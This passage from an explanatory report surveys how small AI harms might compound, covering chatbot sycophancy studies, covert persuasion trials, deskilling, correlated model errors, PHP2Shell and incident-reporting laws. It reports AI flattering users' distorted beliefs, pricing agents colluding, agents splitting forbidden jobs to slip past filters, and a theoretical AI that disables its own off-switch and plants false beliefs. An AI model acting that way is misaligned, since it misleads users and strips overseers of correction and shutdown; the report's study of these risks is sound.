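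Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June. Growth in use cannot explain a rising share, and a shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it, because the share also rose within those subjects. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of conversations they rate may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. Users may also have grown more willing to talk about their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual over several months, with no jump on release. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell,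 whereas unchecked compounding would be expected to keep them rising.

The paper argues that repeated episodes "compound", since people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. That is plausible, but the study examined each conversation separately and could not follow anyone from one to the next. It did find escalation *within* conversations. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, users sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built something more elaborate on it. Conversations involving moral judgements or delegated decisions mostly stayed at a steady level. So there is some evidence of a feedback loop for one of the three harms, within single conversations.

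Users who were vulnerable, or strongly attached to Claude, also had higher rates of these problems. One harm may make another more likely, but loneliness could cause both the attachment and the distorted beliefs. The correlation could also come from the grading, since the same AI model graded both from the same transcript.

Training could create a larger feedback loop. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. If companies train chatbots to win approval, they might reward flattery and get more of it. The study tested part of this with 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model picked the one it scored highest. Companies use such models in training to predict what people will like. Choosing from more answers barely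 changed the share of disempowering picks. This suggests that training of that kind would neither amplify the problem nor correct it.

Harms from AI could accumulate if people keep using it after it fails them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, and mistakes did little to put them off. One business owner kept using a chatbot that had promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She also credited the chatbot with helping her escape a religious cult, so she may have had good reason to keep using it. People with unstable lives used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Some participants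 worried that they were losing skills even as they felt more capable. The study recruited people who already used AI every day, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped because a chatbot harmed them badly.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Manipulation is the first item in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, and many people fear that a company could slowly shift public opinion by quietly biasing its chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states, who used it normally for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural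 opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect on that question alone might be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more precise index of three questions, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which was small but probably real, while the open conversation produced a shift of 0.36 standard deviations.

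The chatbot's covert persuasion did not appear to compound. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in its effect. The third of participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to the platform to create openings. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which is a modest form of correction.

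The experiment could overstate or understate how well covert persuasion would work elsewhere. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans hold firm views, so it would probably work less well on abortion or immigration. But they kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study. The 21-point shift comes from people whom the researchers had steered into the conversation, and the survey measured it straight afterwards, so some of it may have faded. But in a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

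All this is good evidence against one supposed slow harm, gradual and hidden political persuasion. It has little bearing on users who go to a chatbot seeking confirmation, because they start the conversation themselves and keep returning to the subject. It also doesn't address what would happen if AI wrote most of what people read, the cultural change that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

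Loss of skill is more directly connected to compounding, because it makes a later failure of the technology more damaging. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations.

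The drop is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but it might have another cause. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Only 19 doctors took part, and nobody randomly assigned them to work with or without AI before testing them. If the loss of skill is real, it is an example of the hospital problem described earlier, with a six-point drop whenever the AI is unavailable. It would become a loop only if less skilled doctors relied on the AI more and lost still more skill as a result. Three months of data cannot show whether that happens or whether the loss levels off.

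*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils had access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone sat unaided. They did not notice that they had learned less, which is a reason for caution about the gains that Beacock and colleagues recorded. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers, instead of answers, did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared. So a fairly modest change in design can prevent most of the loss of skill from using AI, at least in a classroom where someone has a reason to make that change.

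Over a longer period, a profession can lose skill because it stops training beginners. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a labour-market report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, can be read as an example of this. It reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms not hiring people rather than from layoffs, and the report treats AI as a possible cause.

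The timing fits AI, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but American interest rates also rose steeply from 2022, and many firms had hired too many office workers during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the trend line, because white-collar hiring might have slowed anyway. A better test would compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do, ideally within the same firms. If AI is the main cause, hiring fewer beginners in 2026 would leave fewer experts in 2040, making it harder for people to take the work back. The harms to the labour market and to human skill would then be compounding. For now, it is uncertain whether AI reduced hiring, and nobody has measured how the reduction affects later expertise.

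### Shared errors and shared software

Kasirzadeh's account depends on failures spreading, which could happen more easily if many organisations relied on systems that make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

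Shared errors make backups less useful, but they are not compounding in themselves, because one model's mistake does not cause another's. Suppose two systems check the same work and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but if their errors coincide completely, 10% do, and the second check catches nothing extra.

Companies often test AI models by using one model to grade another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes had become more similar as the models became more capable. Both results concern models that are now well behind the best, so researchers would have to repeat the work to know whether the trend has continued. The results do support one specific claim about compounding, that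 a fault in one model does more damage when the model that should catch it has the same fault. The amount of extra damage depends on whether anyone else is checking and what they use to check.

Ordinary software offers a real example of what happens when a shared dependency fails. Some 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that a security team called Calif then used AI to help turn them into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October 2026.

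Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell immediately. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts by the next day, although German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) reported that some attempts came from botnets and were meant to capture more machines. A botnet is a clear example of compounding, because each captured machine can help capture others. In this case g was close to zero, because the attempts were failing and most of the published attack code worked only in laboratory conditions, according to dozens of experts who spoke to Greig.

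Some attacks succeeded within a week. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), one security firm counted at least six successes, and another, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into 24 firewalls. The attackers had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. They went beyond the first stage on only two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaws alone did not give the attackers full control of a firewall, so they combined these with a separate flaw in Linux. Together the flaws did more damage than either would have done alone, which meets the second test for compounding on a very small scale.

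The mass break-in that many had feared had not happened by the end of October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported more than 22.6 million potentially affected systems exposed to the internet, but no compromised site running WordPress, the popular website software. Whittaker credits the early fixes, which reached the largest hosts without the secret spreading widely, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. People can repeat that kind of coordination, but the difficulty of the flaws was luck. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

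A slower problem, the strain on maintainers, may prove more important than the attacks. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising as AI finds flaws faster, while the number of contributors stays about the same. If a growing backlog delays each fix, every new flaw leaves the others open for longer, and the harms compound by exhausting the maintainers. Records of the backlog and of the time taken to fix each flaw could test this fairly easily. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a new flaw that reopened the route. That might mean the maintainers had too little time for a thorough repair, or simply that more people were now looking at the same code.

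### From one domain to another

The accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues depend most on harms that spread from one part of society to another, and there is little evidence of this happening. The PHP episode provides one example, since Constantin also reported that banks in Japan went offline. This was apparently a precaution, because Japanese officials had seen no successful attack. The flaw in web software interrupted finance because people were cautious, not because one system's failure caused others to fail, and the banks were left much better off than if attackers had emptied them.

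Reactions can also cross domains and act as a brake. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres, which house the computers that run AI, in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The measures would restrict construction, and opponents of data centres complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

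This is the kind of organised resistance that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. Economic and environmental costs led to political action within a few years, while people still had votes that counted and developers still needed their land. But measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results do not show what the whole country thinks. A company that one county turns away can build in another. And a vote about water and electricity does nothing for a pupil who has stopped learning algebra or a man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him. Such resistance works on costs that residents can see from their own homes, but several of the harms that might compound go unnoticed by the people they affect.

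Within single domains, researchers have good evidence for some individual steps in a feedback loop, and for at most one full cycle. They have almost no evidence of links between domains. No study, for example, has followed a set of towns to learn whether those that lost more office jobs became easier to deceive or slower to repair their software. This is partly because doctors count adenomas, political scientists survey voters and security firms log attacks, each in a different population, so a link between their subjects could exist without appearing in anyone's data. The lack of findings is therefore only weak evidence against compounding across society, but people who believe in it are relying on argument rather than observation.

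## What would safety research study that it now mostly leaves out?

Most safety researchers study AI one model at a time, so few would come across a link between harms in different parts of society. A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards if needed, and releases it. Lost skills, shared errors and overworked software maintainers mostly appear later, once many people and systems depend on one another.

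### One model at a time

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how this testing works at Google DeepMind. They want to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Researchers begin by working out how someone could do severe harm with a model, for instance by using it to make a biological weapon. They then set a "capability threshold", the level of skill at which the model would make that harm significantly easier than existing tools do. (This is a level of skill in a machine, and has nothing to do with thresholds in the sense of points of no return.)

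Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build the weapon with a model's help, so researchers use substitutes, such as questions about pathogens, hacking exercises, or trials in which people use the model to attempt a difficult task. If the model does badly, the company can argue that the model can't do the harm and needs no extra safeguards. Researchers can't repeat the tests constantly, so they set a warning level some way below the threshold to give the company time to prepare.

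It makes sense to examine the model when the danger is a takeover by a misaligned AI. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the system itself, so examining the model can be enough to find it, at least for the inputs that researchers try. For other dangers, they add, researchers have to look at how people deploy the model. Even a model's measured skill depends on how it is set up. In one case they cite, researchers raised performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

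### How every model can pass while things get worse

Suppose a petrol station uses AI to set its prices, and the AI cuts the price whenever a cut would win enough customers. If the rival across the road changes its prices once a day, an early cut wins a whole day's trade, so the AI cuts its price and drivers pay less. Then the rival buys the same AI, which matches any cut within minutes. Cutting the price now wins almost no customers, so neither system does it and both prices stay high. An inspector who tested the AI against a rival that changes its prices once a day would see it lower prices and have no reason to fail it, because drivers pay more only when the two systems compete with each other.

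Other harms occur in too few conversations to attract attention, but are large in total. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of seeing no cases. If people held 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), there would be about 76,000 cases daily. The usual tests for dangerous capabilities would not cover them, since agreeing with a deluded person takes no dangerous skill.

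A model can also do harm by working well. A better system for spotting growths in the bowel would score higher on every test of accuracy, but it might leave doctors less practised at finding them when it fails. An office that dismisses its human experts usually does so because the AI is good at their job. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that whole systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions. More demanding tests of each AI would not catch these harms, because no individual AI is faulty.

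### What DeepMind leaves out, and why

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes (harm that the AI did not foresee) and the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. They define a structural harm as one that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Their examples include gradual disempowerment, for which they cite Kulveit and colleagues, and the possibility that everyone comes to rely on the same AI assistant for moral decisions.

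They then set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own remedy, and many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. What counts as a solution may also depend on a political discussion that engineers cannot settle. They still expect some of their technical work to help, because a government that wants AI to follow a loosely worded rule needs developers who can train models to do so.

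This is a reasonable division of labour for a company, which cannot rewrite the tax code and perhaps should not try. But Shah and colleagues give a weaker argument when they describe structural risks as slow enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". They also find it plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030, and that automated research will then speed up progress so much that people have very little time to notice problems and respond. That would leave less time to address structural problems too. Having more time also helps little if people are losing the means to act. Shah and colleagues leave the search for remedies to future work, without saying who should do it.

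### What other researchers cover

A large review suggests that most academic researchers have also concentrated on faults in single systems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for mainly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety up to 1 November 2023. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or distorted images. The other groups, from largest to smallest, were poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration (where a learning system tries something dangerous), adversarial attacks, changing conditions and undesirable behaviour. The few papers on the existential risk of superintelligence were in the smallest group.

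In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy. She uses the review to argue that AI safety is much broader than the fear of extinction and resembles older fields such as aviation safety. The evidence supports both claims. For accumulative risk, though, it matters more that nearly all eight categories describe ways a single system can fail. The exceptions include some work on groups of learning agents and some on whether a system is safe in its wider setting, but neither was large enough to form its own category.

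The review cannot show that nobody studies the wider harms. It left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the work on long-term risk appears, and it predates the recent growth in AI agents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose findings applied only to one field of use, such as medicine, so they would have left out research on doctors who lose their skills. Such work appears in medical and economics journals, where safety researchers may never see it.

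### Mapping how harms interact

Safety research would study which harms make others worse, and by how much. Kasirzadeh asks for ways to map chains of causes, identify the important feedback loops and calculate how small risks combine. The usual method is to draw a causal map, with an arrow for each effect, then build a simulation that tracks how quantities such as the number of trained staff or unrepaired faults change over time.

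The maintainers of PHP, the web language that attackers targeted in October 2026, would make a good sample project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they could fix 100 flaws a month if nothing were waiting. Each open flaw takes up some of their time in queries and repeated checks, which costs a tenth of a fix per month. If B is the number of open flaws and 80 new reports arrive each month, then

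monthly change in B = 80 − (100 − 0.1 × B) = 0.1 × B − 20

A backlog of 100 open flaws shrinks by 10 a month, while a backlog of 250 grows by 5 in the first month and by more each month after that, because a larger backlog slows the work. The threshold is 200, and a team whose backlog passes it will not recover without outside help. If AI raises the number of reports to 90 a month, the threshold falls to 100. A team with 150 open flaws that had been catching up would then fall behind, even though it was working just as hard.

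A count of open flaws would not have revealed this, so the model adds information. But its result depends on the tenth of a fix, which somebody has to measure. Sahoo's simulation of failing institutions had the same weakness. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to check such models against history and experiments. For PHP, they could fit the model to the first half of the records and see whether it predicts the second half. No comparable records exist for how, say, public distrust affects the repair of power grids. A causal map of such effects is a set of guesses, though researchers can still use it to decide which guess would be most useful to check.

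### Many agents at once

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves and often use software tools, increasingly interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways these interactions can go wrong. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they have the same goal, come into conflict, or collude against everyone else. One of the report's case studies, on algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market, is a real counterpart to the petrol stations example. The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and unstable dynamics.

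Google DeepMind has begun to fund such research. Its announcement *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that the past decade's work centred on individual models. Together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, the company is offering up to $10 million for multi-agent safety research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists grants of up to $1 million. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

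Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* identifies testbeds as the most urgent need for funding. These are simulated environments in which many advanced agents with different owners can interact for long periods. Researchers could use them to study how groups of agents fail, whether the protocols that agents use to identify and trust one another withstand attack, and how people might oversee a large population of agents.

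For example, a team could build a market with hundreds of trading agents and vary their number, their mix and who can communicate with whom. A regulator could monitor instability that grows smoothly with the market's size, but if it jumps at some size, as the call suggests it might, small trials would make larger markets look safer than they are. The team could also test remedies, such as limits on how often an agent may act, or circuit breakers that halt trading. Another project would look for abilities that agents have only as a group. The call cites research on splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, so that each agent's safety filter allows its piece.

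The main difficulty is making experiments with many agents realistic. Running hundreds of frontier agents is expensive, so researchers may use smaller models trained to imitate them, but these might behave differently in exactly the situations that matter. Schmidt Sciences asks applicants to say when their results would and wouldn't carry over to real deployments.

This programme suits the collapse route well because it deals with cascading failures. It is also relevant to a takeover, since a group of agents might resist being shut down. It is less useful for gradual disempowerment, because a network of agents could be stable, honest and cooperative while people had no say in what it did.

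### Keeping people's influence over institutions

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work on that problem. One is to measure how much influence people still have. Another is to limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets or taxing the income that AI generates. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have a strong reason to get around limits that cost them a lot of money, and a country that limits AI alone may fall behind others.

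A third kind would strengthen people's influence directly, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, or AI "delegates" that bargain on a person's behalf as fast as other AI systems do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, however, that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because a state that follows public opinion closely is more exposed if AI distorts that opinion. The fourth kind, which they call "ecosystem alignment", would study how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human ends. This research barely exists yet, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

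Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper and wrote about disempowerment spirals as Raymond D, turned these broad aims into smaller tasks in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). Some are historical, such as explaining how the British aristocracy lost its power with so little bloodshed and why oil did not turn Norway into a rentier state. Others concern what keeps property rights stable and when they have broken down. Davidson's argument that people could live off their capital depends on those rights surviving. Douglas also proposes experiments, such as simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether they can escape from a bad arrangement that no single agent has reason to leave.

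Douglas also wants someone to study the dangers of AI together. Putting AI development under a single national laboratory would probably reduce racing between companies, and with it the risk of misalignment. But it might also make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power relative to the state. Researchers who study one danger at a time would miss this tradeoff.

Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these tasks in 10 to 20 hours, a sign of how little anyone has done. The hardest task is to develop a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's values. Douglas's best guess is that this will have to wait for well-aligned AI of nearly human ability. If so, that work depends on the success of ordinary alignment research.

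### An AI that aims to keep people powerful

A more technical proposal would build the concern into the AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that rewards an AI for preserving people's ability to achieve whatever they might want. The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people with a given goal behave, but it does not need to know anyone's actual goals.

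For each possible goal, let C be the chance that a person attains it, reduced if it takes a long time. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can certainly reach any one of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only 90% of the time, the figure drops to log₂ (4 × 0.81), or about 1.7 bits. The power of a whole group is

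P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people)

where ξ, a positive number, sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. Take ξ = 1 and two people. If each has 2 bits, P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is about −0.09, although the total is the same. Even if the first person's power were unlimited, P would only rise to 0. An AI with this objective would therefore not help one of them to dominate the other, which speaks to the fear that AI will leave a few hundred people in permanent control. The full objective also counts power in the future and prefers it to be steady and certain.

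Heitzig and Potham worked out what such an AI would do in several very simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long lists. It would ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, but would not keep asking endlessly. With a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time, one order and one confirmation would be about right. It would also make binding promises, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

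The results on switching the AI off are less comforting. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analysed, the AI would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It might refuse even a pause if people relied on it heavily. They also admit that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another to improve cooperation, and that it could gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else. They are unsure whether these effects are bad, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it. That defence holds only if the formula measures human power well, and a mistaken AI that nobody can destroy is close to the older picture of sudden catastrophe. They call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach, which seems the right next step.

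A more promising suggestion is for designers to make the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too much, which would address the loss of human skill that makes a later failure so damaging. So far, though, this is an idea in a theoretical paper, and a company whose income depends on heavy use of its AI may not want to adopt it.

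### Existing work that serves more than one purpose

Some current research would remain useful whichever account of the danger is correct. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal a hidden goal before a takeover. It could also show a judge whether an AI's advice rests on the facts of a case. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers first wanted interpretable models to address social harms such as unfair decisions, and now use related methods on existential risk.

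Similarly, companies already monitor chatbot use to find people who try to obtain dangerous help. The records of that use can also show a slow change in how a chatbot affects people, as Sharma and colleagues' study did. Kulveit and colleagues want more of this monitoring, which requires companies to look for harms that break no rule and to publish what they find.

The table gives a rough judgement of where each line of work helps. "AI control" means measures that limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, such as restricting what it can access.

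| Existing work | Sudden takeover | Collapse after many harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Could expose hidden goals | Could find faults that models share | Lets people check the reasons for AI advice |
| Monitoring in use | Can catch attempts to evade control | Can catch faults and attacks early | Can track influence on users |
| Reliability | Some help | Leaves fewer faults to spread | May speed up the replacement of people |
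| Aligning a model with its developer's intent | Central | Some help | Necessary but insufficient |
| AI control | Central | Some help | Little help |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Central | Helps with cyberattacks and pathogens | Little help |

A more reliable AI causes fewer blackouts and wrong diagnoses, which is good for a fragile society. It also removes one of the best reasons to keep a human in the job. Reliability research is still worthwhile, but a laboratory that counts all of it as protection against slow risks is ignoring this second effect.

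### Is this just social policy?

A sceptic could say that much of the new programme is ordinary social policy under another name. Economists already study taxes and jobs, competition authorities pursue price-fixing, and political scientists know far more than AI researchers about why democracies last. Douglas's list includes a related objection, that humanity will have every incentive to solve these problems anyway, so people who could work on other existential risks should do that instead.

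The criticism is correct about part of the programme. People who have designed taxes should lead the work on taxing AI companies, for example. But the existing disciplines often assume that things AI might change will stay the same. Douglas complains that many attempts to model the future economy treat property rights as fixed, when the question is whether those rights would survive once property owners had stopped contributing anything. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between companies, but two pricing systems may keep prices high without one. Some of the experiments also need access to advanced models and the skill to run them in large numbers, which few economics departments have.

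One way to sort the projects is by whether they would look different if AI were just another labour-saving machine. Retraining schemes for office workers probably wouldn't, so safety researchers can leave them to others. Studies of agents that copy themselves clearly would look different, as would studies of officials who use AI to judge whether they rely on it too much. The historical projects fall in between, and would go best if historians did them with someone who understood the technology. Markets will also take care of some problems. Schmidt Sciences expects this for parts of its own agenda and wants to fund only the work that markets won't cover.

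### Would AI that complements people buy much time?

Douglas also suggests building AI that works with people instead of replacing them. One project is a benchmark that scores a person and an AI as a team, so that companies would compete to improve the team's result. Another would give other professions tools like Cursor, a code editor in which programmers work alongside AI. Douglas admits that training a model to ask questions at the right moment is harder than training it to convince users that it has done what they wanted, and that tests with real users are expensive.

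Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, discussed the idea with Douglas and doubted it would achieve much. Greenblatt expected full automation to arrive quickly anyway, so at best the idea would delay it slightly or make people somewhat more productive for a short time beforehand.

Douglas agreed that full automation was the likely outcome and did not claim that this was the most important work. But there may be a period when AI is more capable than people, and people with AI are more capable still. Douglas thought this period would be an especially good time to get useful things done, and so worth starting earlier and making longer. Companies might also be building general-purpose agents partly because they are the obvious target. If so, attractive alternatives could draw some investment away.

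Greenblatt was not persuaded, because the most effective way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer. Useful products attract more money to AI. Any delay to full automation would have to be minor. The pressures behind disempowerment would not be much weaker in the meantime if AI companies still had most of the control and few other people had the tools. Another participant added that much of the economic value of AI comes from removing the human completely, because a system that can do 90% of the tasks may capture almost none of that value.

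Greenblatt has the better argument on timing, and Douglas offered no evidence that complementary tools would slow anything down. The case for these tools is stronger when the aim is to preserve particular skills. The Turkish school trial suggests that design can protect a skill even when it delays nothing. Douglas said that complementarity matters much more for some tasks than for others. It probably matters most in jobs where human judgement protects other people's influence, such as judging, auditing and running elections. A benchmark for those jobs would be a better use of scarce researchers than one for general office work.

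## How could accumulating risk be measured and a threshold detected in advance?

Finding out whether people's influence is shrinking, or how far society is from a threshold, requires measurements repeated over years. A benchmark for judges or auditors can show only how well people work with AI today. Companies and governments already collect records of AI incidents, and researchers have proposed indicators of human influence. A more ambitious idea comes from ecology and climate science, where some researchers think very different systems show the same statistical signs as they approach a threshold.

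### What incident records collect

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gather cases of harm, largely from news reports. They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but a trend in the number of cases is hard to interpret, because

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

If AI use doubles and the share of incidents that get reported rises by half, the number of reported incidents triples even though AI is no more dangerous per use. Slow harms hardly appear in the count. For example, if a doctor gradually gets worse at spotting growths in the bowel, there is no single event for a journalist to report.

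Laws that make reporting compulsory could at least steady the last term. *California SB 53* (2025), whose text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation, came into force in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Three kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is the closest thing in the law to an early warning, and it would be a warning of a takeover.

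The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of California's wording, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, instead of 15 days. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT also warns that the federal government may try to override both state laws. If it succeeded, the incident records would end soon after they began.

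In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The European Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was planned to start a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A separate article covers high-risk systems, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American ones because it includes breaches of fundamental rights and harm that AI causes indirectly.

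According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that providers should keep records continuously because the early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of it. These records would also help with slow harms if providers had a reason to review them. Under the current rules, that reason is an incident, and a slow harm may never produce one.

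### What a "single incident" leaves out

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". During the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

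Suppose that AI systems acting alone steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, for a total of $2 billion, twice the legal threshold. A lawyer might argue that this was a single incident if one gang ran the whole campaign, but nobody could if 1,000 unrelated gangs each robbed one company. The thefts would then not count as a catastrophe under the law.

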